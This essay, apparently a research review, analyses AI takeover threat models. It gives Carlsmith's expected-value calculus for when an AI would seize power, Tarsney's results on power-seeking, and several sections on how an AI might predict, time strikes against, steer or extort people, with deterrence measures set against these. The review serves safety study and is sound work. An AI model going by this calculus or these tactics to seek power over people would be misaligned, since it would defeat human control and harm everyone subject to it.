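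The point about many routes also has limits. Carlsmith notes that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could make it averse to lying, manipulation and hacking, to anything people would not approve of at the time, and to takeover itself. Together, these inhibitions might block most routes. An aversion to ruling people without their consent would count against every route, because it concerns the result. But it is difficult to give an AI such an aversion reliably, in a form that it would not reinterpret to permit takeover.

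Without the assumption that takeover would be easy, Carlsmith finds the case for expecting an AI to seize power "much less clear", even if the AI is superintelligent. Someone might be able to rob the local drug store and get away with it, but how hard that would be still affects whether it is worth trying. Similarly, ordinary training might produce AIs with little interest in a 1% chance of taking over the world if the attempt required a lot of lying, stealing and murder, even if it would serve some of their long-term goals.

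### How likely success has to be

The earlier example of an AI choosing between holding back and seizing power can include these factors. Holding back is still worth 0.6 to the AI. Success is worth 1, less a path cost of 0.1. Here the path cost stands for what the AI dislikes about the things it would have to do, and it would remain even if nobody resisted. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, c the path cost, f the value of failure and r the value of restraint. Seizing power is the better choice if

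p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f > r

As long as success is worth more than failure, this is the same as

p > (r − f) / (1 − c − f)

| Value of restraint | Value of failure | Path cost | Seizing pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 | never pays |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.84 if failure is worth −1 instead of 0, so people can deter an AI by making failure worse for it, even if its attempt is just as likely to succeed. Carlsmith lists this as a possible form of option control but urges great care with it on ethical and prudential grounds.

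The prospect of failure matters less as success becomes more certain, but it still matters while any doubt remains. If success is worth 1, restraint is worth 0.6, and the process of seizing power itself subtracts 0.1, then at a 99% chance of success, failure would have to be worth less than about −29 to deter the AI. The risk of failure might therefore restrain an AI that dreads some outcome far more than it values winning, but most AIs would accept the risk.

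If restraint is worth 0.95 and the path cost is 0.1, the AI holds back even when success is certain, because a successful seizure is worth only 0.9 to it. It has no strategic reason to hold back in that case, since nobody can stop or punish it. This restraint is fragile if the AI has many routes to choose from. If it finds one with a path cost below 0.05, a seizure that is certain to succeed becomes the better choice again.

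The value of restraint depends on the AI's goals. An AI with modest goals might achieve nearly all of them through lawful work, and greater ability could make that easier, so a wider capability gap might raise r as well as p. An AI that wants as many resources as possible would be much less satisfied with what it could get lawfully, because people would keep using resources it wanted.

The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate, which may be wrong. An AI that overestimates its advantage, like the Europeans in Hume's account, could try to seize power when a better-informed AI would not. The attempt might fail, but people could still suffer a great deal before it did.

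### Vulnerability before takeover is easy

Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely quickly. But he doesn't think this is obvious, partly because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and people could use them to guard the superintelligent one. He is also unsure how much advantage superintelligence gives over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

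He worries more about a broader situation that he calls a global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in this condition when its continued control over its future depends on some combination of people succeeding in their active efforts to restrict what AIs can do and AIs choosing not to seek power even though they have a real chance of getting it. A decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case of this condition.

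The definition of global vulnerability covers both a developer relying on security measures to close off every dangerous option and one that already knows its AI could break out and is relying on the AI not wanting to. Carlsmith distinguishes global from local vulnerability, in which a failure does not put humanity's control at serious risk. For instance, an AI might be able to manipulate its own training to protect its goals but be unable to escape or take over. People could still correct that failure if they noticed it, whereas a failure under global vulnerability has a substantial chance of being permanent.

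Global vulnerability can begin well before an AI has an incentive to seize power. It requires only that a takeover attempt have a non-trivial chance of success, perhaps a few per cent. In the example with restraint worth 0.6 and failure worth 0, seizing power is not the AI's better option until its chance of success is about 67%. Between those two points, humanity is vulnerable, but the risk of failure restrains the AI.

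For this reason Carlsmith rejects the assumption that an AI will take any chance it gets to seize power unless developers have actively trained it not to. He compares the situation to running an experiment near a supervolcano. The scientists need the volcano not to erupt, and they may take precautions, but perhaps it wouldn't have erupted even without them.

An AI that holds back because it might fail can become dangerous without any change in its goals. The AI in the example holds back when its chance of success is 50%, but tries to seize power if greater capability raises that chance to 70%. People would have learned little from its long record of good behaviour about what it would do at 70%, unless they knew why it had behaved well.

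Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligent AI to lead to some kind of global vulnerability. He is more hopeful about preventing a single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but that hope depends on help from other powerful AIs, which could also seek power, together or separately. People could also use AI systems that don't plan or that care only about the immediate future, as well as tools whose properties they can verify. In some areas, defence may be easier than attack.

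### How far power attracts agents with unknown goals

Predicting an AI's choice with Carlsmith's framework requires knowing a good deal about what the AI wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much people could predict without that knowledge. His agents make a series of choices that lead, partly by chance, to one of a finite number of final outcomes. They are expected-utility maximisers, so they choose whatever gives the highest average value by their own standards. Tarsney draws their goals at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time.

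In this setting, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. More money or computing power might have this effect if it made an agent better at whatever it attempted.

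Most real choices aren't like this, because each option closes off possibilities that another leaves open. Tarsney illustrates this with an example that is easiest to follow with four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers A, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers B, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

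Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict this choice for every probability distribution over goals that meets his conditions. Turner's POWER measure ranks every state, but the ranking could change with a different distribution.

Absolute power avoids the problem because it lets an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so both agents in the example would want it. No real agent is likely to have such power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that it would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. The AI that values restraint at 0.95 fits the first exception, and an AI for which failure would be disastrous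 may fit the second.

Tarsney contrasts this with a complex multipolar world, which has many centres of power, like the present human world. Even the most powerful people in such a world can't come close to absolute power. Seeking power is usually very risky, and it rules out some things that people want, such as a quiet, private life. Instrumental convergence might therefore be of relatively little use in predicting what AI agents would do there. Tarsney's argument supports part of the claim about a capability gap, since a gap that put near-absolute power within reach would make an AI's choice more predictable. Whether a gap would put such power within reach is a separate question, which depends on what other people and AIs could do about it.

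Tarsney's results also assume that agents care only about final outcomes. An AI with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse power even when having it would lead to better outcomes. Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about an AI's preferences should consider an attraction to power-seeking just as likely as an aversion, so the general tendency to seek power might survive. But developers don't choose preferences at random and would presumably try to train an aversion. Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will resemble randomly generated ones.

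He would most like to know how likely an AI would be to seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. We can't answer that in general without good assumptions about the AI's goals, but a toy calculation shows how much the consequences of failure could matter. Suppose that success is worth 0.9 to every AI after the path cost, and that the value of restraint varies evenly across AIs from 0 to 1.

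| Chance of success | Share that seize power if failure is worth 0 | Share that seize power if failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 70% | 63% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 71% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

At even odds, the worse outcome from failing deters every AI that would otherwise have made an attempt. When success is certain, it deters none, and only the 10% that value restraint above 0.9 hold back. The even spread of values is invented, and successful training could move most AIs into that last group. Still, as the chance of success rises, safety depends less on what people can do to an AI that fails and more on what the AI values.

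An AI that wants absolute power does not necessarily want people to have none. In an example from Tarsney, a group of friends are ordering pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any combination of toppings that one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

They can all have this power only because we work out each person's power while holding the others' dispositions fixed. If one asked for anchovies while another insisted on no fish, at least one of them would turn out not to have it. Tarsney finds it plausible that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power is at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent has more of it only if others have less.

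If people went along with whatever an AI suggested, the AI would have nearly absolute power without seizing it. It would then have little to gain from a takeover, although people would be no safer if its suggestions were harmful. If people would refuse some of its suggestions, the AI has a reason to disempower them. Whether it acts on that reason depends partly on how effectively they could resist.

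## How accurately people can be predicted

The claim about the capability gap assumes that an AI expecting people to resist could predict who would resist, when and how. How plausible this is depends on whether the AI has to predict people on average, a particular person, an organisation, or a whole society reacting to something new.

Averages are easiest to predict because individual surprises tend to cancel out. Suppose an AI gives an unusual order to 1,000 employees, each of whom is equally likely to obey or refuse, independently of the others. Nobody can predict what any one of them will do, but 95% of the time, between about 470 and 530 will obey.

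However, a single exception can ruin some plans. If each of those employees has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the order to the police, the AI should expect one report, with a 37% chance of none. It could therefore know the exact reporting rate without knowing whether anyone would report the order.

An organisation can be more predictable than its members because it follows rules and routines, but a close decision can depend on one person. Suppose an AI predicts each vote on a committee of nine with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent. It will be right about the winning side 98% of the time when it predicts a unanimous vote, but only 61% of the time when it predicts a vote of five to four.

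A society's response to something new is even harder to predict. The AI has no record of how people responded to it before, and people influence each other. One public refusal can lead to thousands more, and the errors in a forecast then add up instead of cancelling out.

### Results from experiments and surveys

Binz and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote the data out as text and used it to further train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted behaviour accurately when the researchers changed the story around a task or the structure of the problem, and in domains that were new to it.

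The comparison with other models doesn't show how often Centaur's predictions are right. It could predict better than every earlier model and still get many individual choices wrong, especially in tasks where people are inconsistent.

Critics have mostly disputed what Centaur reveals about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to have the first unified model of human cognition when they published the work in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also examines whether a model that reproduces behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it. An AI that only needed to predict people in familiar situations could ignore this dispute. In unfamiliar situations, a model that matches behaviour without capturing its causes is more likely to fail. Centaur's success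 in new domains is some evidence against this worry, but those domains were experimental tasks, which are very different from events such as a political crisis.

The best-known evidence on predicting particular people comes from simulations of individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 1,000 real adults in the United States. They recruited participants through an opt-in online panel with demographic quotas, and an AI interviewer spoke to each one for two hours. The simulations drew on the interview transcripts and participants' survey answers. Two weeks later, participants answered questions again so the researchers could see how consistent each person's answers were.

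Simulations based on interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's AI strategy, reports this result. The 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If they repeated 80% of them, for example, the simulations would match 68%. People's inconsistency also limits how well any predictor, however capable, can predict them from their earlier views.

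Results for groups are similar. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a specialised model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 82.9% and 80.9% when given a few examples. The 400 test cases came from families of surveys in the specialised model's training data, and a prediction of no difference counted as half right.

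The same work also compares the predicted share of people giving each answer with the actual share. On new questions from familiar survey families, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to make the specialised model's predictions exactly right. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of about 5.6%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the national figures, and predicting differences between groups reduced the error by about one percentage point.

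Researchers have also simulated whole societies. *Conditional Endorsement* mentions one simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 artificial agents. Such simulations are harder to check, because nobody can repeat a shock to a society two weeks later to see whether it responds the same way.

None of these tests involved people who were trying to mislead the model. The participants in Centaur's experiments made their choices before the model existed, Park and colleagues' participants agreed to talk about themselves for two hours, and the European data come from survey respondents. The results may therefore overstate how well an AI could predict someone who knew about it and wanted to mislead it. But a far more capable AI might predict people much better than current models do, particularly if it could read years of their private messages.

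### What randomising protects

Someone who wants to be unpredictable can toss a coin. In the game of matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. One of them, the predictor, wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they don't. If the other player chooses by tossing a fair coin, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, so even the most intelligent predictor only breaks even on average.

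A player who shows heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 a round on average, because the predictor can show heads in every round, winning 60% of them and losing 40%. Showing heads exactly half the time isn't enough to prevent losses, since a player who alternates between heads and tails will lose every round once the predictor notices the pattern. The player has to use a coin whose result the predictor can neither forecast nor observe before making its own choice.

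The minimax value of a game of pure conflict is the average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies it is 0, which a player can guarantee by flipping a fair coin, but in some games it is very poor. Suppose a guard can protect one of ten warehouses and a thief picks one to rob. Every robbery succeeds if the thief can predict the guard's choice, and nine out of ten still succeed if the guard chooses at random. No other way of choosing does better against a thief who knows the guard's method, so more guards would help more than a better source of randomness.

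Randomising is more useful for deterrence. In the earlier example of an AI that could seize power or hold back, the AI could foresee when people would be unready and strike then, so they would have to be ready all the time to deter it. If people instead toss coins to decide when to be ready, and the AI can't find out the results, being ready half the time is enough to make it always hold back.

Keeping the result of the coin toss secret may be harder than tossing the coin, because guards and disconnected servers leave traces. Randomising also can't ensure that people's readiness is enough to stop the AI. And people don't always want to be unpredictable, since in some games a player gains from being predicted.

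### Sensitivity to small causes

People may be hard to forecast even when they aren't trying to be. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, using chaos theory, which studies systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the classic example. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less well than historical records for the same place do.

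Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" to mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics. It could not escape this limit without perfectly precise measurements, which do not seem possible. More precise measurements help, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes an example from pinball, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about five at each collision. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more collisions, and a millionfold improvement would add between eight and nine.

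This argument works best against stories in which an AI plans a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a long chain of events that the AI has planned and no human could follow. If the chain passes through enough chaotic steps, no AI could plan it.

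It is unclear how much of human behaviour is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics at every scale, from molecules to societies, and says that some behaviour is predictable long in advance. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain, for example, can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they regard its overall effect on behaviour as an unsolved problem.

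The statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its details aren't. For example, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not the temperature on a particular day next July. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably. Chaos might therefore hinder an AI only slightly if it needs to know how a large population will respond on average, but much more if its plan depends on a particular minister's mood next spring.

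In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply similar reasoning to strategy. They accept that AI systems may become far better than people at processing information, but argue that this advantage shrinks as plans extend further into the future and involve more people. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to avoid questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort makes a difference.

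Barak and Edelman compare an AI that advises a human chief executive with one that runs the company. The adviser can explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy too complex to explain, so the board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman expect little benefit from such strategies in a world much less orderly than chess. They think people who have AI tools with short-term goals could compete well with an AI that makes long-term plans.

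Barak and Edelman cite data on Swedish men who took tests for the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had cognitive scores about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.6 for mayors and 1.2 for doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leading large organisations, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

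These figures aren't much of a guide to what a superhuman AI could do. Companies and voters choose leaders for their experience, connections and ambition as well as their intelligence, and the differences between Swedish men may be tiny compared with the gap between people and such an AI. Barak and Edelman admit that they haven't proved their claims. A reader commenting on their essay points out that an AI wouldn't have to be better at long-term strategy in general, because a single plan with a large enough advantage would suffice. The point about people with AI tools is stronger, because an AI's lead over people working without such tools could greatly exaggerate its real advantage.

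A bid for power might not take long. If an AI could succeed within three days, it would need only short-range forecasts, and Barak and Edelman expect superior information processing to help most with those.

### Correcting course instead of forecasting

An AI could also pursue a distant goal without a long forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally well to humans, who make plans and carry them out in the same chaotic world. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader points out that people cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever happens. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball in areas where they can still control it. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that a player doesn't need infinitely precise measurements to avoid the points where tiny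 differences have large effects.

Repeated correction can keep small errors from building up, as in pinball. If a player knows the ball's position to within 1 millimetre and the uncertainty grows fivefold at each collision, the uncertainty would in theory exceed nine kilometres after ten collisions, so the ball could be anywhere on the table. But if the player could locate the ball to within 1 millimetre again after every collision and correct its course each time, the uncertainty would never exceed 5 millimetres.

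This is a good reply to the claim that chaos would make a superintelligence harmless. But an AI has to stay in contact with people to steer them this way. A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggests that if someone's mind is chaotic and the AI has to keep intervening to influence it, a retreat in nature might be enough to free them.

The same discussion includes the argument that people could cancel out an AI's interventions with much less intelligence than it has by checking and correcting more often, unless the AI could disable them. If they based their decisions on a source of randomness that the AI couldn't influence, its small interventions would be even less likely to add up to a large effect.

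An AI that relies on correction therefore needs less foresight but more opportunities to act. It has to observe people, reach them in time and have a way to affect them, and each intervention gives them another chance to notice what it is doing. The argument then depends less on prediction and more on whether the AI can easily prevent people's responses.

### How much larger a predictor has to be

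Game theorists have studied how much computing power a player needs to predict an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) measures the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its next move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. The machine has no other memory, so the number of states limits how much of the game it can take into account.

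Two such machines play a game of pure conflict over and over again. The smaller has n states and the larger has f(n). Each player chooses its machine at the start, possibly at random, and the payoff is the average per round. Ben-Porath proved that the larger machine gains nothing in the limit if its size grows more slowly than exponentially:

if log f(n) / n → 0 as n grows, the value of the repeated game → the value of a single round

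Once n is large, a machine with n² or even n¹⁰⁰ states therefore has no lasting advantage over one with n states. The larger machine needs exponentially more states, and in matching pennies the threshold is about 2ⁿ. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) explains that with 2.001ⁿ states the larger machine can predict almost every move the smaller one makes, and that with 1.999ⁿ it still does nearly as well.

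A machine with n states can repeat any sequence of n heads and tails, and there are 2ⁿ such sequences. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) shows that a machine able to beat every n-state opponent needs a separate loop of states for each essentially different sequence, which takes about 2ⁿ states in total. The paper also proves that 2ⁿ times some polynomial in n is enough states to win all but a finite number of rounds against any such opponent.

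Ben-Porath's own method also works for other games but needs many more states. The larger machine goes through a list of every machine its opponent might be. It plays the best response to the first one until it loses a round, then moves on to the next, until it reaches the right one. Makarov's method for matching pennies needs fewer states because the predictor only has to predict what its opponent does while the opponent is losing.

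The threshold looks different when we measure memory in bits. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so a predictor that needs 2ⁿ states needs about n bits. Ignoring the polynomial factor, the requirements for matching pennies are roughly as follows:

| Memory of the smaller player | Its number of states | Memory the predictor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 137 gigabytes |
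| 300 bits | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | More bits than there are atoms in the observable universe |

An ordinary computer has enough memory to predict the first player, and a large one has enough for the second. No computer could be sure of outguessing a player who made the best use of 300 bits. People can remember far more than that, but they don't necessarily use their memories to be unpredictable. A person who shows heads 60% of the time is easy to exploit, however complicated their brain is. People can also be unpredictable without using any memory, by flipping a fair coin to choose each move.

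The predictor also needs time to learn. According to Neyman and Spencer, a predictor with enough memory approaches complete success if the number of rounds is much larger than n log n. For an opponent with 1,024 states, n log n is about 10,000, using base-2 logarithms. An AI couldn't learn how people respond to a seizure of power by attempting one thousands of times, although it could study how they behave in other situations.

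The exponential gap applies to a predictor that has to infer how its opponent works from the opponent's moves. If the predictor already knows the opponent's machine except for its starting state, n² states are enough. Makarov's calculations for machines with up to four states suggest that n might be enough. An AI that knew people's plans, or had an accurate model of their minds, could therefore need a much smaller advantage in computing power than Ben-Porath's theorem suggests.

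### Ismail's impossibility proof

What each side knows about the other is also crucial to a proof by the economist Mehmet Ismail. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that a superhuman AI cannot exist if three assumptions hold:

- Freedom of the Mind: the AI can't digitally clone a person's brain in a way that lets it predict the person's decisions.
- Access: the person can read the AI's source code at any point in a game and take its strategy as given.
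- Rationality: the person chooses the best response to that strategy.

Ismail calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative person in at least one game, the person never outperforms it, and experts never judge its play below average. One player outperforms another if it earns a higher expected payoff when the two play each role equally often.

The proof uses the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue. The total payoff grows as the game goes on, but each player would rather stop than continue and have the other stop on the next turn. The argument runs as follows:

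1. Suppose the AI expects both players to choose best responses throughout. Whoever has the last move will stop, so the other player should stop one move earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The AI therefore stops at once.
2. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue at their first opportunity, and they earn much more as a result. Stopping at once would therefore be below average. In a game with ten moves, an AI that stopped immediately more than 75% of the time would average less than 4.5, while Ismail sets the bar at 5. A superhuman AI must therefore continue at least a quarter of the time.
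3. The person reads the AI's strategy and chooses the best response to it. The AI can't predict this response, and its own strategy can't be a best response in return, because then the game would end at the first move.
4. The person earns more than the AI in both roles. By definition, the AI isn't superhuman after all.

Ismail's proof works because the person can, in effect, treat the AI's strategy as fixed and respond to it. The claim about the capability gap depends on the opposite assumption, that the AI can treat people's behaviour as fixed and optimise against it. Harris and Suo took this second approach, holding the human's policy fixed and letting the AI respond. Freedom of the Mind also rules out the kind of prediction in dispute. The result therefore shows what would happen if people could predict the AI and it couldn't predict them, but not whether a far more capable AI would ever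 be in that position.

Ismail accepts that the theorem fails if any of the assumptions is false. Without Access, the person would have to rely on a belief about the AI's strategy, and that belief could be wrong. Without Freedom of the Mind, the AI might predict what the person will choose and outperform them in every game.

Even with Access, Rationality is a demanding assumption. A person can't tell what a complicated system will do by reading its source code, and running a copy to find out could take as much computing power as the AI itself uses. Makarov notes that beating even one known automaton with n states requires n states. A person could therefore have a complete description of the AI and still be unable to work out the best response to it.

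Ismail's definition of superhuman is also very strict. An AI that earned slightly less than a person at the centipede game, after the person had read its source code, would not qualify even if it was better at everything else, though it might still be able to seize power.

Ismail recommends strictly regulating attempts to clone human brains digitally, banning AI access to people's brains, and making AI research widely accessible. These proposals fit the game, in which a player who can read the other has the advantage. But publishing an AI's code would give people that advantage only if they could also work out what the AI was going to do and respond before it changed its plans.

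## Why a predicted player can keep bargaining power

An AI that could predict every choice people made would have a great advantage in many situations. But in some games, if people knew it could predict them, the AI would be worse off than if it had no foresight.

### The paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver's favourite outcome is to go straight while the other swerves, and both like a collision least. If an AI drives one car and a person drives the other, they rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) as follows:

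| | The AI swerves | The AI goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| The person swerves | Person 3, AI 3 | Person 2, AI 4 |
| The person goes straight | Person 4, AI 2 | Person 1, AI 1 |

Now suppose the AI foresees what the person will do. If it foresees a swerve, it does best to go straight, which gives it 4 instead of 3. If it foresees that the person will go straight, it does best to swerve, which gives it 2 instead of 1. A person who knows this can expect 2 from swerving and 4 from going straight, so the person goes straight and the AI swerves. The AI forecasts correctly and responds as well as it can, yet it gets its second-worst outcome. If we treat the ranks as amounts, two drivers who tossed coins would average 2.5 each.

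A person can exploit the AI's foresight because it makes the AI a follower, which responds to the person's move as the email company retrains its spam filter after every move by the spammers.

More accurate predictions can make it safer for a person to defy the AI. Suppose the AI's forecast is right with probability q and the AI always acts on it. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, the person averages 1 + 3q by going straight and 3 − q by swerving, so going straight is better when the forecasts are right more than half the time. If a collision is worth −100 to the person instead of 1, the forecasts have to be right more than 98% of the time. A person facing that loss might therefore go straight only if the AI's forecasts were nearly perfect.

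The political scientist Steven Brams called this problem the paradox of omniscience. In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), he uses game theory to ask how ordinary people would fare against a being with supernatural powers. He defines omniscience as the ability to predict an opponent's choice before play begins. He stresses that the book is not a work of science and tests nothing by experiment.

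There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. In the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds that in only six of these games, including Chicken, the ordinary player gets the best outcome because the opponent is omniscient, while the omniscient player gets an inferior one. In two more games, the ordinary player gets only the next-best outcome, and both players miss an outcome they would prefer. The paradox is therefore uncommon, and it can't arise in a game of pure conflict, where knowing the opponent's move never hurts. The paradox matters for AI because a bid for power could resemble Chicken if people and the AI would each rather give way than fight.

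### What the person needs

The person has to know that the AI can foresee their choice. Someone who thought the AI was guessing might swerve to be safe, and the AI would then go straight and get 4.

The person must also be able to stick to the choice, because a bluff can't work against a perfect predictor. If the person intends to go straight but would panic at the last moment, the AI foresees the swerve and keeps going. A government would be in the same position if it threatened to shut down a data centre but would relent as soon as hospitals and banks complained.

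Groups may become firmer by choosing firm representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) reports an experiment in which participants voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own subgroup's success and disregarded the risks to the whole community. Such representatives might do well against an opponent that always gives way but could be disastrous against one that doesn't.

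Finally, the person keeps bargaining power only if a collision is worse for the AI than swerving alone. Suppose the AI drives a tank and would rather collide than swerve alone (it ranks a collision 2 and swerving alone 1). Going straight is now better for the AI whatever the person does, so the person swerves to avoid a collision. The AI gets its best outcome without predicting anything, whereas in the ordinary game it had to give way even though it could predict the person's threat perfectly.

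Brams proposes a way out for the omniscient player, which he calls the theory of moves. The players' first choices only set a starting position, from which they can move and countermove while looking ahead. Suppose both drivers have swerved. If the AI switches to going straight, the person can go straight too. The AI then has to swerve to escape the collision, which leaves it with 2 and the person with 4. The AI can foresee this, so it stays where it is and keeps its 3. The person reasons the same way, so the compromise holds.

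This reasoning works only if the players can survive a collision and keep playing. It fits disputes that can escalate and then subside, such as a trade war, better than a struggle for control that one side could win permanently. Brams himself found that moves and countermoves do not resolve a second version of the paradox in some games. Jordan (2023) goes further in *Game theory and omniscience*, arguing that the paradox has no resolution in games with the normal rules. He concludes that omniscience helps a player in some games and hurts in others.

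### Extortion in a repeated game

Chicken ends after one choice, but people would probably deal with an AI many times. In a long relationship, a player can steer an opponent with rewards and punishments. Game theorists often study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

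Before 2012, game theorists generally assumed that neither player had a simple way to force an unfair division on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. An extortionate strategy consists of four probabilities, which say how likely the player is to cooperate after each possible result of the previous round. The extortioner can choose them so that, over the long run and whatever the partner does,

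extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

The 1 is each player's payoff if both always defect. The extortioner's gain above that level is χ times the partner's, where χ is the extortion factor.

For a factor of 3, Press and Dyson give a strategy that cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the partner did, and 0 after neither did. The partner does best by cooperating every time, and the extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The partner gets 3 in those seven rounds and 0 in the other four, which averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 and 5 respectively, which averages 41/11, or about 3.73.

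A partner who refuses by always defecting brings both players down to 1. The table compares this with full cooperation for several extortion factors:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Partner's average | Cost of refusal to extortioner | Cost of refusal to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
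| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.94 | 0.59 |

As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's best average approaches 4.33 and the partner's falls towards 1, where the partner has no reason to cooperate. An extortioner therefore has to leave the partner some gain from cooperating.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. One, an evolutionary player, adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering what the opponent is thinking. It drifts towards full cooperation because each step raises its score, even though the extortioner's score rises more. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, the evolutionary player always ended up scoring 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

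A related strategy can hold the partner's average score at any chosen level between 1 and 3, whatever the partner does. A player could slowly change that level in response to the partner's behaviour, rewarding an arbitrary habit and leading an evolutionary partner to acquire it. An AI might shape people this way if they attended only to their own results.

Extortion doesn't take great intelligence. An extortion strategy uses four numbers and a memory of one round, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives the partner no advantage against it. In principle, a pocket calculator could extort a brilliant learner that only adapted to its own rewards. A capability gap therefore doesn't determine which side extorts the other.

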